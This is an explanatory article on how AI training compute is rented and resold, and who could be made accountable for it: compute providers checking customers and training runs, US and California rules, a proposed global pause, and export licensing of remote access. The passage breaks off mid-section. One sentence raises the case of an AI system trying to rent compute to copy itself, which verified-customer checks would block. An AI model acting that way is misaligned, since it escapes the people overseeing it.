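# Who is accountable for AI models trained on rented computing power

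## How AI training capacity is rented and resold, and what each party can see

Training a large AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Some of the best-known AI developers own almost none of the computing power, or compute, that they use. They rent it from compute providers, firms that give customers access to AI chips they own or lease. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes this practice to the upfront cost of building data centres and the savings from running them at scale. A provider may itself rent from another firm, and its customers may have customers of their own.

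### One cluster and the companies around it

A cluster is a set of chips wired together closely enough to work on one model. A chip maker such as Nvidia designs the chips and sells them, often to a server maker that builds them into racks. A landlord supplies the building and the power connection. An operator installs the racks, keeps them running and sells access to them. People usually mean the operator when they speak of a cloud or compute provider, and an operator whose main business is renting out AI chips is called a neocloud. A reseller may lease part of the cluster and rent it to others. The tenant runs a workload on the cluster, which may be a training run (the computation that produces or substantially changes a model) or the work of answering users' requests. The tenant may belong to another company, and that company to a third, up to an ultimate parent.

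| Party | What it owns | Contract it holds | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The design, and the chips until sale | Sale to a server maker or a large buyer | Buyer's name, payment, size of order, shipping address |
| Server maker | The racks until delivery | Sale to the operator or to whoever finances it | Buyer's name, payment, delivery site, later repair requests |
| Landlord | Building and power connection | Long lease with the operator or the tenant | Leaseholder's name, rent, power draw, who comes through the door |
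| Operator | The racks, or a lease on them | Rental contract with a tenant or a reseller | Customer's stated identity, payment, location of the chips, hours of use, power draw, how hard the chips are working |
| Reseller | Often no chips at all | Lease from the operator, rental contract with the tenant | Tenant's stated identity and payment, hours sold, sometimes more |
| Tenant | The code, the data and the model | Rental contract with the operator or reseller | Everything about its own workload |
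| Ultimate parent | The tenant, often through other companies | Usually none with the provider | Whatever it has the tenant tell it |

The landlord can tell from the electricity meter that something big is running, but not what it is. The operator can see more. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider has at least its billing records and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. They think this is probably enough to distinguish a training run from other work and to measure the compute it uses, though in 2024 they were describing methods that providers could develop. To learn finer details, such as what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, the provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data, which it does not normally have.

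Tenants worry about what their providers can learn. In its October 2026 prospectus for a public share offering, Anthropic warned that its cloud suppliers, which also compete with it, may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Forlini also describes software that Anthropic uses to assign workloads to particular chips and providers. When a developer splits its work this way, each provider sees only part of it. Amazon, for example, can measure what runs on its own cloud but not what runs on Google's.

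The same prospectus shows that different companies can own, operate and use the same chips. Under a programme named Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and houses them in dedicated buildings that other firms run for it. One of those firms is Fluidstack, which develops and operates data centres (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The chip leases from Broadcom, a chip company, run for five years, while some of the power and building contracts run for twenty. In another arrangement, a financing vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle is the chips' legal owner and carries about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of which Broadcom guarantees, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A law that put duties on "the owner of the chips" would apply to this vehicle, which exists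 to hold hardware and debt and is probably the party least able to answer questions about a training run. The operator knows how hard the chips are working, regardless of who owns them.

### Forms of rental

The simplest way to rent training capacity is by the hour from a cloud provider. The customer opens an account, chooses how many chips to rent and can stop at any time. The provider's invoices are a fairly accurate record of use, because customers have little reason to keep paying for idle chips.

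Some developers instead lease a whole cluster for several years. In November 2026, OpenAI leased 457 megawatts of capacity for six years from TensorWave, a neocloud that runs AMD chips (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). The industry measures big clusters by their power supply, and OpenAI's whole fleet drew about 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025. Leases of this kind often oblige the tenant to pay whether or not it uses the chips. Anthropic's agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon all set minimum payments "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The bill is then not evidence of how much computing took place, so a provider that wanted to know would have to measure it on the hardware.

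In colocation, the tenant brings its own machines and rents only space, power and cooling. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) contrasts this with partnership deals in which Anthropic and OpenAI buy reserved chip capacity, networking and storage. A colocation landlord sees less than an operator does, because the machines and their readings belong to the tenant.

Resale puts another company between the operator of the hardware and the customer using it. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes start-ups that lease capacity from cloud companies and resell it without owning any chips. Other start-ups resell capacity because they rented too much. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* said in December 2026 that such companies were quietly trying to rent out their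 surplus. One is a well-known company that earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, according to Faisal (2026), *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, a second-hand account of the same reporting. Microsoft, one of the largest providers, also gets some of its compute from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In each case, the operator has the hardware readings and the reseller has the customer's name, and neither has both unless their contract requires them to share.

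Finally, a developer can use its own data centres or its parent company's. No outside provider is then in a position to check the developer, and a rule written for providers and their customers might not cover the arrangement at all. Heim and colleagues anticipated this and argued that an AI company should not escape the rules by labelling its use as internal.

### Who rents from whom in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has estimated how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives middle estimates of 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under a million for Meta's AI laboratory and about 615,000 for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The ranges around these estimates are wide. Google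 DeepMind's runs from 1 to 2.5 million, mostly because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between its own laboratory, its other products and its paying customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the renters in this group. OpenAI's largest suppliers are Oracle, with contracts worth about $300 billion, and Microsoft, with a $250 billion commitment, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Amazon supplies both companies under contracts worth $248 billion in total. The tracker counts contracts at face value, including sums that are only upper limits, so its figures are a better guide to who supplies whom than to what anyone will pay. In August, OpenAI also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, 2026).

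Anthropic's arrangements are easier to examine because a company that sells shares to the public has to describe them. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to the amended figures in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Zinner writes that it has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceX into 2029, but either side can end those agreements on 90 days' notice after their initial terms expire in January and March 2027. Anthropic has said it trains and serves its Claude models on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Published totals for all of Anthropic's commitments differ by more than $100 billion. Global Data Center Hub attributes the differences to overlapping measures in the filing, which cannot simply be added together.

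The other three developers mostly use fleets owned by their corporate groups, but the groups also trade with one another. Meta has cloud contracts with Google and with the neocloud CoreWeave. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and to Google, which is one of Anthropic's main providers. Some of Anthropic's providers are also shareholders. Google and Amazon each own part of the company, under caps of 14.99 and 12 percent that they can waive, and Microsoft owns shares too. A provider with a duty to check on Anthropic would therefore often be checking on a company that it partly owns and that owes it tens of billions of dollars. This is a reason to doubt how thoroughly it would check, although a bank that monitors a company it lends to is in a similar position.

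Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. A rule that applied only to those five companies would cover most AI compute, but it would leave out most neoclouds and resellers and reveal little about who ultimately uses leased hardware.

### Counting compute and knowing customers

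Rules about training runs usually measure them in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers, and the total over a whole run is a measure of its size. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ of them a second at full tilt. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 such chips for 100 days, which is about 8.6 million seconds, and keeps them working at 40 percent of their top speed. Multiplying it out gives

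10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.6 million × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Twice as many chips for half as long would give the same total. The provider knows the number of chips and the length of the rental from its own contract, but it has to measure or guess the 40 percent.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. When someone opens a company account, the bank verifies the company's papers and the person's passport, asks what the company does and how much money will pass through the account, and gives the account a risk rating. If a company that said it imports furniture starts to receive large sums from strangers and send them abroad the same day, the bank is supposed to notice, ask questions and, if the answers are unsatisfactory, tell the authorities. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, describes a similar system for compute, in which the provider keeps records on each AI developer, creates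 a risk profile and alerts the government if, for example, a developer uses far more compute than its stated project needs.

Finding out who owns the company is harder. The woman at the counter may be a director for hire. Harbour Trading's shares may belong to a second company in another country, and the man who makes all the decisions may appear in neither company's papers. He is the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the business. The ultimate parent is a company rather than a person, but finding it means tracing the same chain of ownership.

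US export officials already expect sellers of advanced chips to try to find out where their customers, and in some cases their customers' users, are headquartered. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes warning signs published in May 2025 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. One is that the seller cannot confirm that the headquarters of the customer, or of its ultimate parent, is outside China, Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Another is that a customer that rents out compute cannot affirm that its own users, with whom the seller may never deal, are headquartered outside China.

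### Three senses of "accountable"

People who say that a provider should be accountable may mean any of three duties. A duty to know requires the bank to find out who is behind Harbour Trading. A duty to report or stop requires it to alert the authorities or freeze the account. A duty to pay requires it to compensate the people Harbour Trading cheated. A party can have one of these duties without the others. A bank that checked carefully and reported promptly may owe the victims nothing, and an employer may have to pay for a crash its delivery driver caused even if the employer had no duty to foresee it.

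Heim and colleagues want providers to do a good deal under the duty to know, by keeping records and verifying customers and their activities. They ask for less under the duty to report or stop, though it extends to cutting off customers who break the rules. They compare providers to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and in some cases refuse to let them board. Lawyers call a private firm in that position a gatekeeper. None of the proposed roles makes the provider pay for harm caused by a customer's model, and Heim and colleagues present the scheme as an addition to the rules on developers.

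The duties can also overlap. Liability under US export law often depends on what a company knew, and Morgan Lewis explains that the legal definition of knowledge includes "reason to know" and awareness that something is highly probable. A firm that deliberately avoids asking can therefore still be liable, so a ban on serving certain customers works in practice as a duty to find out who the customers are.

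There are three competing positions on how to assign these duties. The first would require compute providers to identify their customers and check large training runs. The second would require data centres to obtain a licence depending on whom they serve. BIS has required this since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies. The third would hold the AI developer alone responsible for the models it trains, whoever owns the chips.

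## The case for making compute providers identify customers and check training runs

A developer that trains a large model on rented chips leaves records in its own files and its provider's. Supporters of the first position think governments should be able to consult both. Governments now depend largely on what developers report about themselves, and Heim and colleagues point out that developers have a growing incentive to obscure that information. A customer would find it very hard to falsify the provider's billing records. The provider can also turn the chips off, which no regulator can do directly.

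### Why check at the provider

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) worked the idea out in detail after Microsoft had called for something similar. Janet Egan was then at Harvard and Lennart Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They began with a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting them.

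A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 proposed closing this loophole with a ban. Egan and Heim opposed it because they expected American providers to lose business and China to turn to its own chips or other suppliers. They preferred to let most Chinese customers rent chips while providers monitored them, because they thought rented chips were easier to control than sold ones.

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, which Heim and Egan submitted to BIS in December 2023, compares exporting chips with renting out access to them. When a company exports a chip, the government can decide which country it goes to first. After that, the government has little control over resale, cannot see what the chip is doing and cannot get it back. A buyer can also combine chips from many small sales into one large cluster. With a rental, the provider can recheck the customer's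 identity, see how much computing the customer does and end access at any time.

The comparison describes what a provider could do, but a provider that never asks who its customers are knows no more about them than a careless exporter does. The argument for renting over selling therefore depends on someone requiring providers to check, and nobody required this in 2023.

Egan and Heim also saw domestic uses for the scheme. Seven leading AI companies had recently made voluntary safety and security promises to the White House, and officials had no independent way to check whether they kept them. Provider records would at least show which companies were doing the largest training runs. If Congress later set rules for models above a certain size, the provider could ask for proof of compliance before renting out the computing power. Egan and Heim also considered the possibility that an AI system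 might try to rent compute to copy itself. A provider that deals only with verified legal entities would turn it away.

### Which customers, and what the provider would ask them

The scheme would not affect most cloud customers, because Egan and Heim would apply it only above a threshold of total compute. They suggested setting the threshold at the level used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023, when only a handful of models had reached that level. In a later submission to BIS, they supported a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which no existing model had reached. President Biden had just adopted that figure in an executive order on AI.

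Heim and Egan calculated that a run of that size, 10²⁶ operations, would take 48,000 H100 chips about 60 days at 40 percent of top speed. That is 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $350 million at the $5 an hour they assumed. A customer renting on that scale negotiates with a sales team, often months ahead, rather than filling in a web form, and the provider may build a cluster to order. The provider would therefore know about most runs above the threshold before they began.

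They also expected few borderline cases, because most customers use a tiny fraction of the threshold and a few use far more. To catch gradual increases, the provider would set warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the identity checks, the provider would cut off access.

Egan and Heim propose checks similar to a bank's. The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. For each beneficial owner, it would also collect a date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number. It would check all this against government registers. The customer would describe in general terms what the compute was for and, where relevant, who else would use it. If a company that had rented chips to answer users' requests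 then appeared to be training a model, the provider would reassess it.

Most of this information would stay with the provider. Egan and Heim would require a report to the government only when a customer matched an official "high-risk" profile. Signs might include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods
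- owners, directors or large data flows that tie the customer to a country of concern
- money from an unclear source
- a request for much more compute than developers normally use for the most advanced models.

The last of these does not depend on nationality. An American company with its paperwork in order could trigger a report by planning a run far larger than anyone else's, which is probably the run a government would most want to know about.

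Reports would go to a new unit in the Commerce Department, which would work with BIS and the Treasury office that polices money laundering. Egan and Heim wanted the government to be able to order a provider to suspend a customer that broke the rules. They would have barred companies on the Entity List from renting above the threshold without a licence and left other Chinese companies alone for the time being. They reasoned that American developers would reach the next generation of models first, so the government would learn of any new danger early and could tighten the rules quickly.

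Their submission to BIS also proposed lighter monitoring below the threshold. Every six months, providers would tell the Commerce Department how much compute they had contracted to customers in each region. A sudden rise in small rentals by customers in China might mean that developers there were splitting up large runs or sending minor work abroad to free their own chips for training.

A company about to sell $350 million of computing would surely look into its customer even if the law didn't require it. Heim and Egan acknowledged this overlap, but replied that some companies do only what the law demands and that voluntary checks give the government no consistent reports. Another reason, which they didn't give, is that a seller checks whether the customer can pay, and a front company with a rich and secretive owner may pass that test easily.

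Identity checks add almost nothing for the best-known developers, such as OpenAI. For them, provider records are useful as a second measurement of how much compute they used, taken by someone other than the developer.

### Four jobs for a provider

Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with who the customer is. In 2024, Heim, Egan and other colleagues described a larger role for the provider, as a securer, record keeper, verifier and, in some cases, enforcer.

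Suppose a hypothetical company, Larkspur, rents 50,000 H100s for 60 days, enough for one training run of just over 10²⁶ FLOP. Larkspur tells its provider that it will instead train a dozen small models for drug research, all far below the threshold.

As securer, the provider guards the building, keeps its equipment patched and stops other customers from reaching Larkspur's machines. This protects the public from anyone who might steal the finished model, and it matters just as much if Larkspur is honest. Heim and colleagues think the usual precautions are good enough against opportunists but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. They want stricter standards for providers that host the largest runs, while Larkspur would remain responsible for its own staff and software.

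As record keeper, the provider stores Larkspur's identity and payment details, the number of chips it rented and the hours it used them. Nobody needs to examine these records when they are made. If a model is used in a wave of cyberattacks a year later and investigators suspect Larkspur trained it, they can obtain the records with a warrant and check whether Larkspur rented enough compute to do so. The provider's records are useful here because a dishonest developer may not have kept any useful ones.

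As verifier, the provider checks Larkspur's claims by confirming who owns the company and comparing the declared work with hardware readings. If all 50,000 chips work in sync for two months, Larkspur's claim to be training a dozen small models looks doubtful. How reliably a provider can interpret such signs is a separate technical question. Heim and colleagues propose that the provider first ask Larkspur for an explanation, as a bank does with an unusual transfer, and go to the regulator if the answer is unconvincing. Spot checks might be enough for less risky customers.

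As an enforcer, the provider could refuse to start the rental until Larkspur proved that it had notified the government of a large run, or it could slow or stop a run already under way. This needs new law but no new technology, since providers can already cut off an account. Heim and colleagues call for formal rules on who may have compute at a given scale, and for a way to appeal. They also keep enforcement separate from verification, because the order to stop Larkspur might come from an intelligence agency that knows something the provider does not.

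The first two jobs mostly formalise what large providers already do for commercial reasons. The other two are more contentious because the provider has to judge its own customers and may lose hundreds of millions of dollars if it rules against one. With that much at stake, a regulator will need to check the provider too. Heim and colleagues accept this and suggest inspections and perhaps licences for providers.

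### The federal proposal of 2024

In January 2024, the US government tried to turn part of this into law with a customer-identification proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal drew on two executive orders. In the first, signed on 19 January 2021, President Trump told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators arrived. In the second, the October 2023 order on AI, President Biden added a requirement that these companies report foreign customers that trained large models.

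Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Because that law is about foreign threats, the proposal's main limit was that it could do little about an American developer, however large the model.

In other respects it went far beyond what Egan and Heim had asked for. It set no minimum size for the identity checks and covered ordinary rented servers, free trials and even services that only relay web traffic, whether or not the customer had anything to do with AI. Critics considered this broader coverage ineffective against hackers and bad for privacy and competitiveness. Heim and colleagues declined to defend it and argued only for the part concerning the largest AI customers.

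Each provider would have written its own customer identification programme to suit its business, subject to minimum requirements. It would have had to collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were. A beneficial owner meant anyone who had substantial control of the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. The provider would have had to set out in the programme what it would do when verification failed, such as refusing or closing the account. It would have kept the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account.

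Providers would record the details of customers who said they were American, but would not have to verify them unless the customers turned out to have a foreign owner or resold the service to a foreigner. This gave foreign hackers an obvious reason to claim to be American. BIS seems to have seen the problem, because it asked the public whether the required details would let providers tell foreign customers from American ones.

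Every year the provider would have had to certify to the Commerce Department that it had reviewed its programme, updated it for new threats and complied with the rule. It would also have had to state how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer and how it had resolved each case. A regulator could have used those numbers to decide which providers to inspect, such as a large one that reported no failures.

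Separately, providers would have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that "could result in the training of" a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). The report would have contained little beyond the customer's identifying details and the existence of the run. The Commerce Secretary was to define such models in technical terms and revise the definition over time. Biden's order had set the initial threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

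The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal used much the same broad definition of knowledge as its export rules, so providers could not have avoided liability by deliberately ignoring what their customers were doing. A provider would have committed a violation by having no identification programme or by failing to report a training run it knew or should have known about. Deliberate violations could have led to criminal penalties. The proposal would also have imposed duties on foreign resellers through the American providers that supplied them.

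If Larkspur were a Delaware company, this rule would hardly have affected it. The provider would have recorded its details and, if a foreigner owned a quarter of it, verified that owner's identity. But the training reports covered only foreign persons, and a company incorporated in the United States would apparently not have counted as one. The government also could not have made the provider stop the run, because it could have restricted accounts only where it found a pattern of malicious cyber activity by a foreign person or from a foreign country. Heim and colleagues noted at the time that nothing in the plan would stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later.

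The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took comments on its proposal until 29 April 2024 and expected to give providers about a year to comply once it had a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, including the instruction behind the training reports. His own 2021 order remained in force, so the identity checks kept their legal basis. In February 2026, two years after BIS published the proposal, an automated tracker of federal rules still listed no final rule for it. The remote access rule, which BIS did bring into force, uses export licences instead.

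### California's attempt to cover domestic customers

A state can regulate companies within its borders without a foreign threat. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that was mostly about developers of very large models. One section covered operators of computing clusters and did not distinguish between American and foreign customers.

The section applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which for new models meant one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. The operator had to identify the customer, record its business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to repeat the assessment each time the customer returned for more compute. It had to keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request.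 It also had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was training or running on its machines.

The bill was much closer to what Heim and colleagues had described than the federal proposal was. Larkspur's provider would have had to question it about the dozen small models even if all of Larkspur's owners were Californian. The bill also made the provider partly an enforcer by requiring it to have a shutdown ready, though it left mostly open when the provider should use it.

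The bill defined a computing cluster as one that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at the speed usually quoted for training. A provider with a separate cluster of 50,000 could therefore have rented all of it to Larkspur and perhaps owed no duties under the bill. Biden's order had used the same figure to decide which clusters companies must report, and Heim and colleagues acknowledged that this threshold would miss some clusters capable of training the most advanced models.

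Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected to regulating models by their size and cost, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He was criticising the whole bill, but his objection also applies to the section on computing clusters, which was triggered by the same threshold. A year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which places duties on developers and drops the earlier bill's duties on cluster operators.

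### Refusing unverified customers everywhere

The American schemes mostly aim to find out who is training what. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes customer checks as one part of a "pause button", an international system for blocking training runs above an agreed limit. Most of the writers are independent researchers, and one belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems.

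Governments or an international body would require large providers to check every customer that wants compute above a threshold. The customer would have to prove its identity, document its project and confirm that it meets the safety rules. The provider would have to refuse customers that didn't do this, log all use under each customer's verified identity and report suspicious requests. Regulators would audit the logs and compare customer names with international sanctions lists. Providers that failed in these duties would face fines at first and could eventually be prosecuted.

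For a customer like Larkspur, the main change is that it might need approval before renting. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, it can rent once the provider knows who it is, unless some rule forbids it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow a government to make access depend on a licence, so a fully identified customer could still be refused because nobody had approved its project. During a pause, nobody could get approval for a project above the limit.

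Al Ramiah and colleagues do not expect customer checks to be enough on their own. Their plan also includes a worldwide chip register and devices built into the chips that would stop a training run at a set number of operations. Some of that hardware does not exist yet. Customer checks could start much sooner, but they cannot cover someone who secretly owns a cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they are describing what a pause would require and are not assuming that governments have the will to attempt one.

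### Weak points the supporters admit

The compute threshold is the most awkward part of all these plans, and everyone who proposes one says it will need revising. Egan and Heim concede that by 2023 some models that needed little compute had already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. They would leave those models to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to cover them would send officials too many reports on harmless work. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so each year a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant to cover.

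The threshold can also become too low as available compute grows. In 2023, 10²⁶ FLOP was more than any existing model had used in training. At 40 percent of top speed, the fleet that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours. A threshold meant to catch a few exceptional runs will cover more and more ordinary ones unless somebody raises it, but raising it exempts models that would have been considered alarming two years earlier. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less compute than before. That seems sensible, though it would require a regulator able to change the threshold quickly in either direction.

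A customer might also split one run among several providers to keep each share below the threshold, as money launderers do with bank deposits. Heim and colleagues think this would be very hard for the largest models. They argue that a new generation typically takes about ten times the compute of the last, so a developer trying to hide one below a threshold set just above current models would need more than ten large providers. Smaller runs are much easier to split. A developer training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need only three providers to stay under 10²⁶ at each.

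Providers could detect this by sharing information about their customers, but American antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another. Heim and Egan suggest a cryptographic method that would show two providers which heavy users they have in common without revealing their other customers. Providers would also need the government to confirm that using it is legal.

Customers may also use false identities. Egan and Heim expected some to use shell companies, and wanted to rely on a new US register of company owners that was due to open in January 2024. They still thought determined customers would try to hide, so they proposed that officials investigate some customers directly. This is more realistic than it would be for banks, because so few companies rent computing power at this scale. Heim and colleagues add that AI can now help forge identity documents.

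The provider also cannot easily confirm a customer's stated plans without looking at the customer's code and data. Egan and Heim would instead rely on the size and layout of the cluster and the hours of use.

The hardest case may be a provider that doesn't want to find anything. Heim and colleagues warn that when a developer and its provider are the same firm or close partners, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". In 2024 they gave Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic as examples. They suggest rewards for whistleblowers, outside inspections and, in the longer run, rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Provider checks are attractive because they create a second, independent set of records, but for the largest developers those records are often not very independent. Anthropic's suppliers are among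 its shareholders, and Google DeepMind and Meta mostly use their own groups' chips. The argument is strongest for a company like Larkspur, which is big enough to train a dangerous model and has no financial tie to the firm that rents it the chips.

Finally, all the detailed American plans apply only where the United States has authority. Egan and Heim expected a scheme confined to the United States to work for a while, because American companies dominate the cloud business, but then to start driving customers elsewhere. Heim and colleagues looked to a "club" of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with similar checks. They admitted that this could hurt the American chip industry and would work only as long as the club's members made the best chips.

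## The case for licensing data centres by who their customers are

American export law still applies to a chip after it leaves the United States. An advanced Nvidia chip remains subject to it after a server maker in Taiwan has built it into a rack and an operator in Malaysia has switched it on, and anyone who resells the chip or changes its use may need a licence from BIS. Supporters of the second position want to use this authority to control chip rentals as well as sales. A foreign data centre would need the US government's permission to rent large amounts of computing on American chips to certain customers.

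### Why a rental might need the same licence as a sale

A company can train a model on chips anywhere with a good internet connection. Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the chip rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, that AI chips differ from missiles because "you can dial in remotely". Until November 2026, a company in Shenzhen that needed a licence to buy 2,000 advanced chips could rent the same number in Malaysia without one, send its code and data there, and download the finished model three months later. If the worry is what the company might train, it is hard to see why it should need a licence only when it buys the chips.

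Chinese companies were renting on this scale. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by a data-centre contractor, gives two examples. INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and Tencent secured contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 of them through Datasection, a Japanese provider. BIS (2026) said the remote access rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

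Heim and Egan argued in 2023 that rented chips were less worrying than sold ones, because a provider can monitor a customer and cut it off. A rented chip may be just as useful to the customer and still be easier to control, if someone is watching. But cutting off a customer only helps during the training run. Once the customer has downloaded the model, the provider cannot get it back, just as an exporter cannot get back a chip it has sold. This is a reason to require a licence, because the decision to grant one comes before the rental starts.

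A licence also changes the default. Egan and Heim would have let most Chinese companies rent computing power until the government had a reason to object, whereas a licensing rule bars those companies from renting at scale until the government agrees.

### How the United States came to license rentals

For years BIS held that renting out computing was outside its rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this view to a January 2009 advisory opinion that BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud customer used a machine but never received it, so nobody had exported anything.

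The chip controls of October 2022 depended mostly on where a chip was going. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a test of who was buying it. From 17 November 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (here called a restricted-country company), even if the buyer itself was elsewhere. The embargoed group, known in the regulations as D:5, had 22 members in early 2025, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. They included China, which matters most for AI, as well as Russia, Iran, Haiti and Zimbabwe.

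This headquarters test stopped a Beijing company from buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore but, as usually interpreted, did not stop a Singaporean operator with no Chinese owner from buying the same chips and renting all of them to the Beijing company.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have put most countries under a quota for advanced chips and placed new controls on exporting the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

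That announcement led sellers to ask whether the headquarters test for the most advanced chips had lapsed with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the test from one part of the regulations to another. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test still applied to "all destinations outside the United States".

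Accounts differ on how much went through in the meantime. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have been able to buy Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, but that Trump officials disputed whether there had been a gap at all. Eighteen months looks too long, because only about sixteen months had passed since the AI Diffusion Rule came out, and about twelve since BIS stopped enforcing it. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains that data centres that had received unlicensed chips did not have to switch them off. BIS allowed "bona fide operators" to carry on "until further notice" but, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted, did not define the term.

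In January 2026, BIS made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. For chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, BIS (2026) stopped presuming it would refuse a licence and began reviewing applications case by case. The conditions require the buyer to check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the application must list remote users from certain countries or with an ultimate parent there. BIS was therefore already using licences to make data centres identify their customers, but only for the chips each licence covered.

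Congress was working on a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat some kinds of remote access to controlled technology as exports and so let BIS require a licence for the rental itself. The House passed it by a large majority in mid-January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. It had not become law by 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, listed it as pending legislation.

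### What the remote access rule requires

The government issued the remote access rule without waiting for the Senate. It used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but BIS has to administer it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

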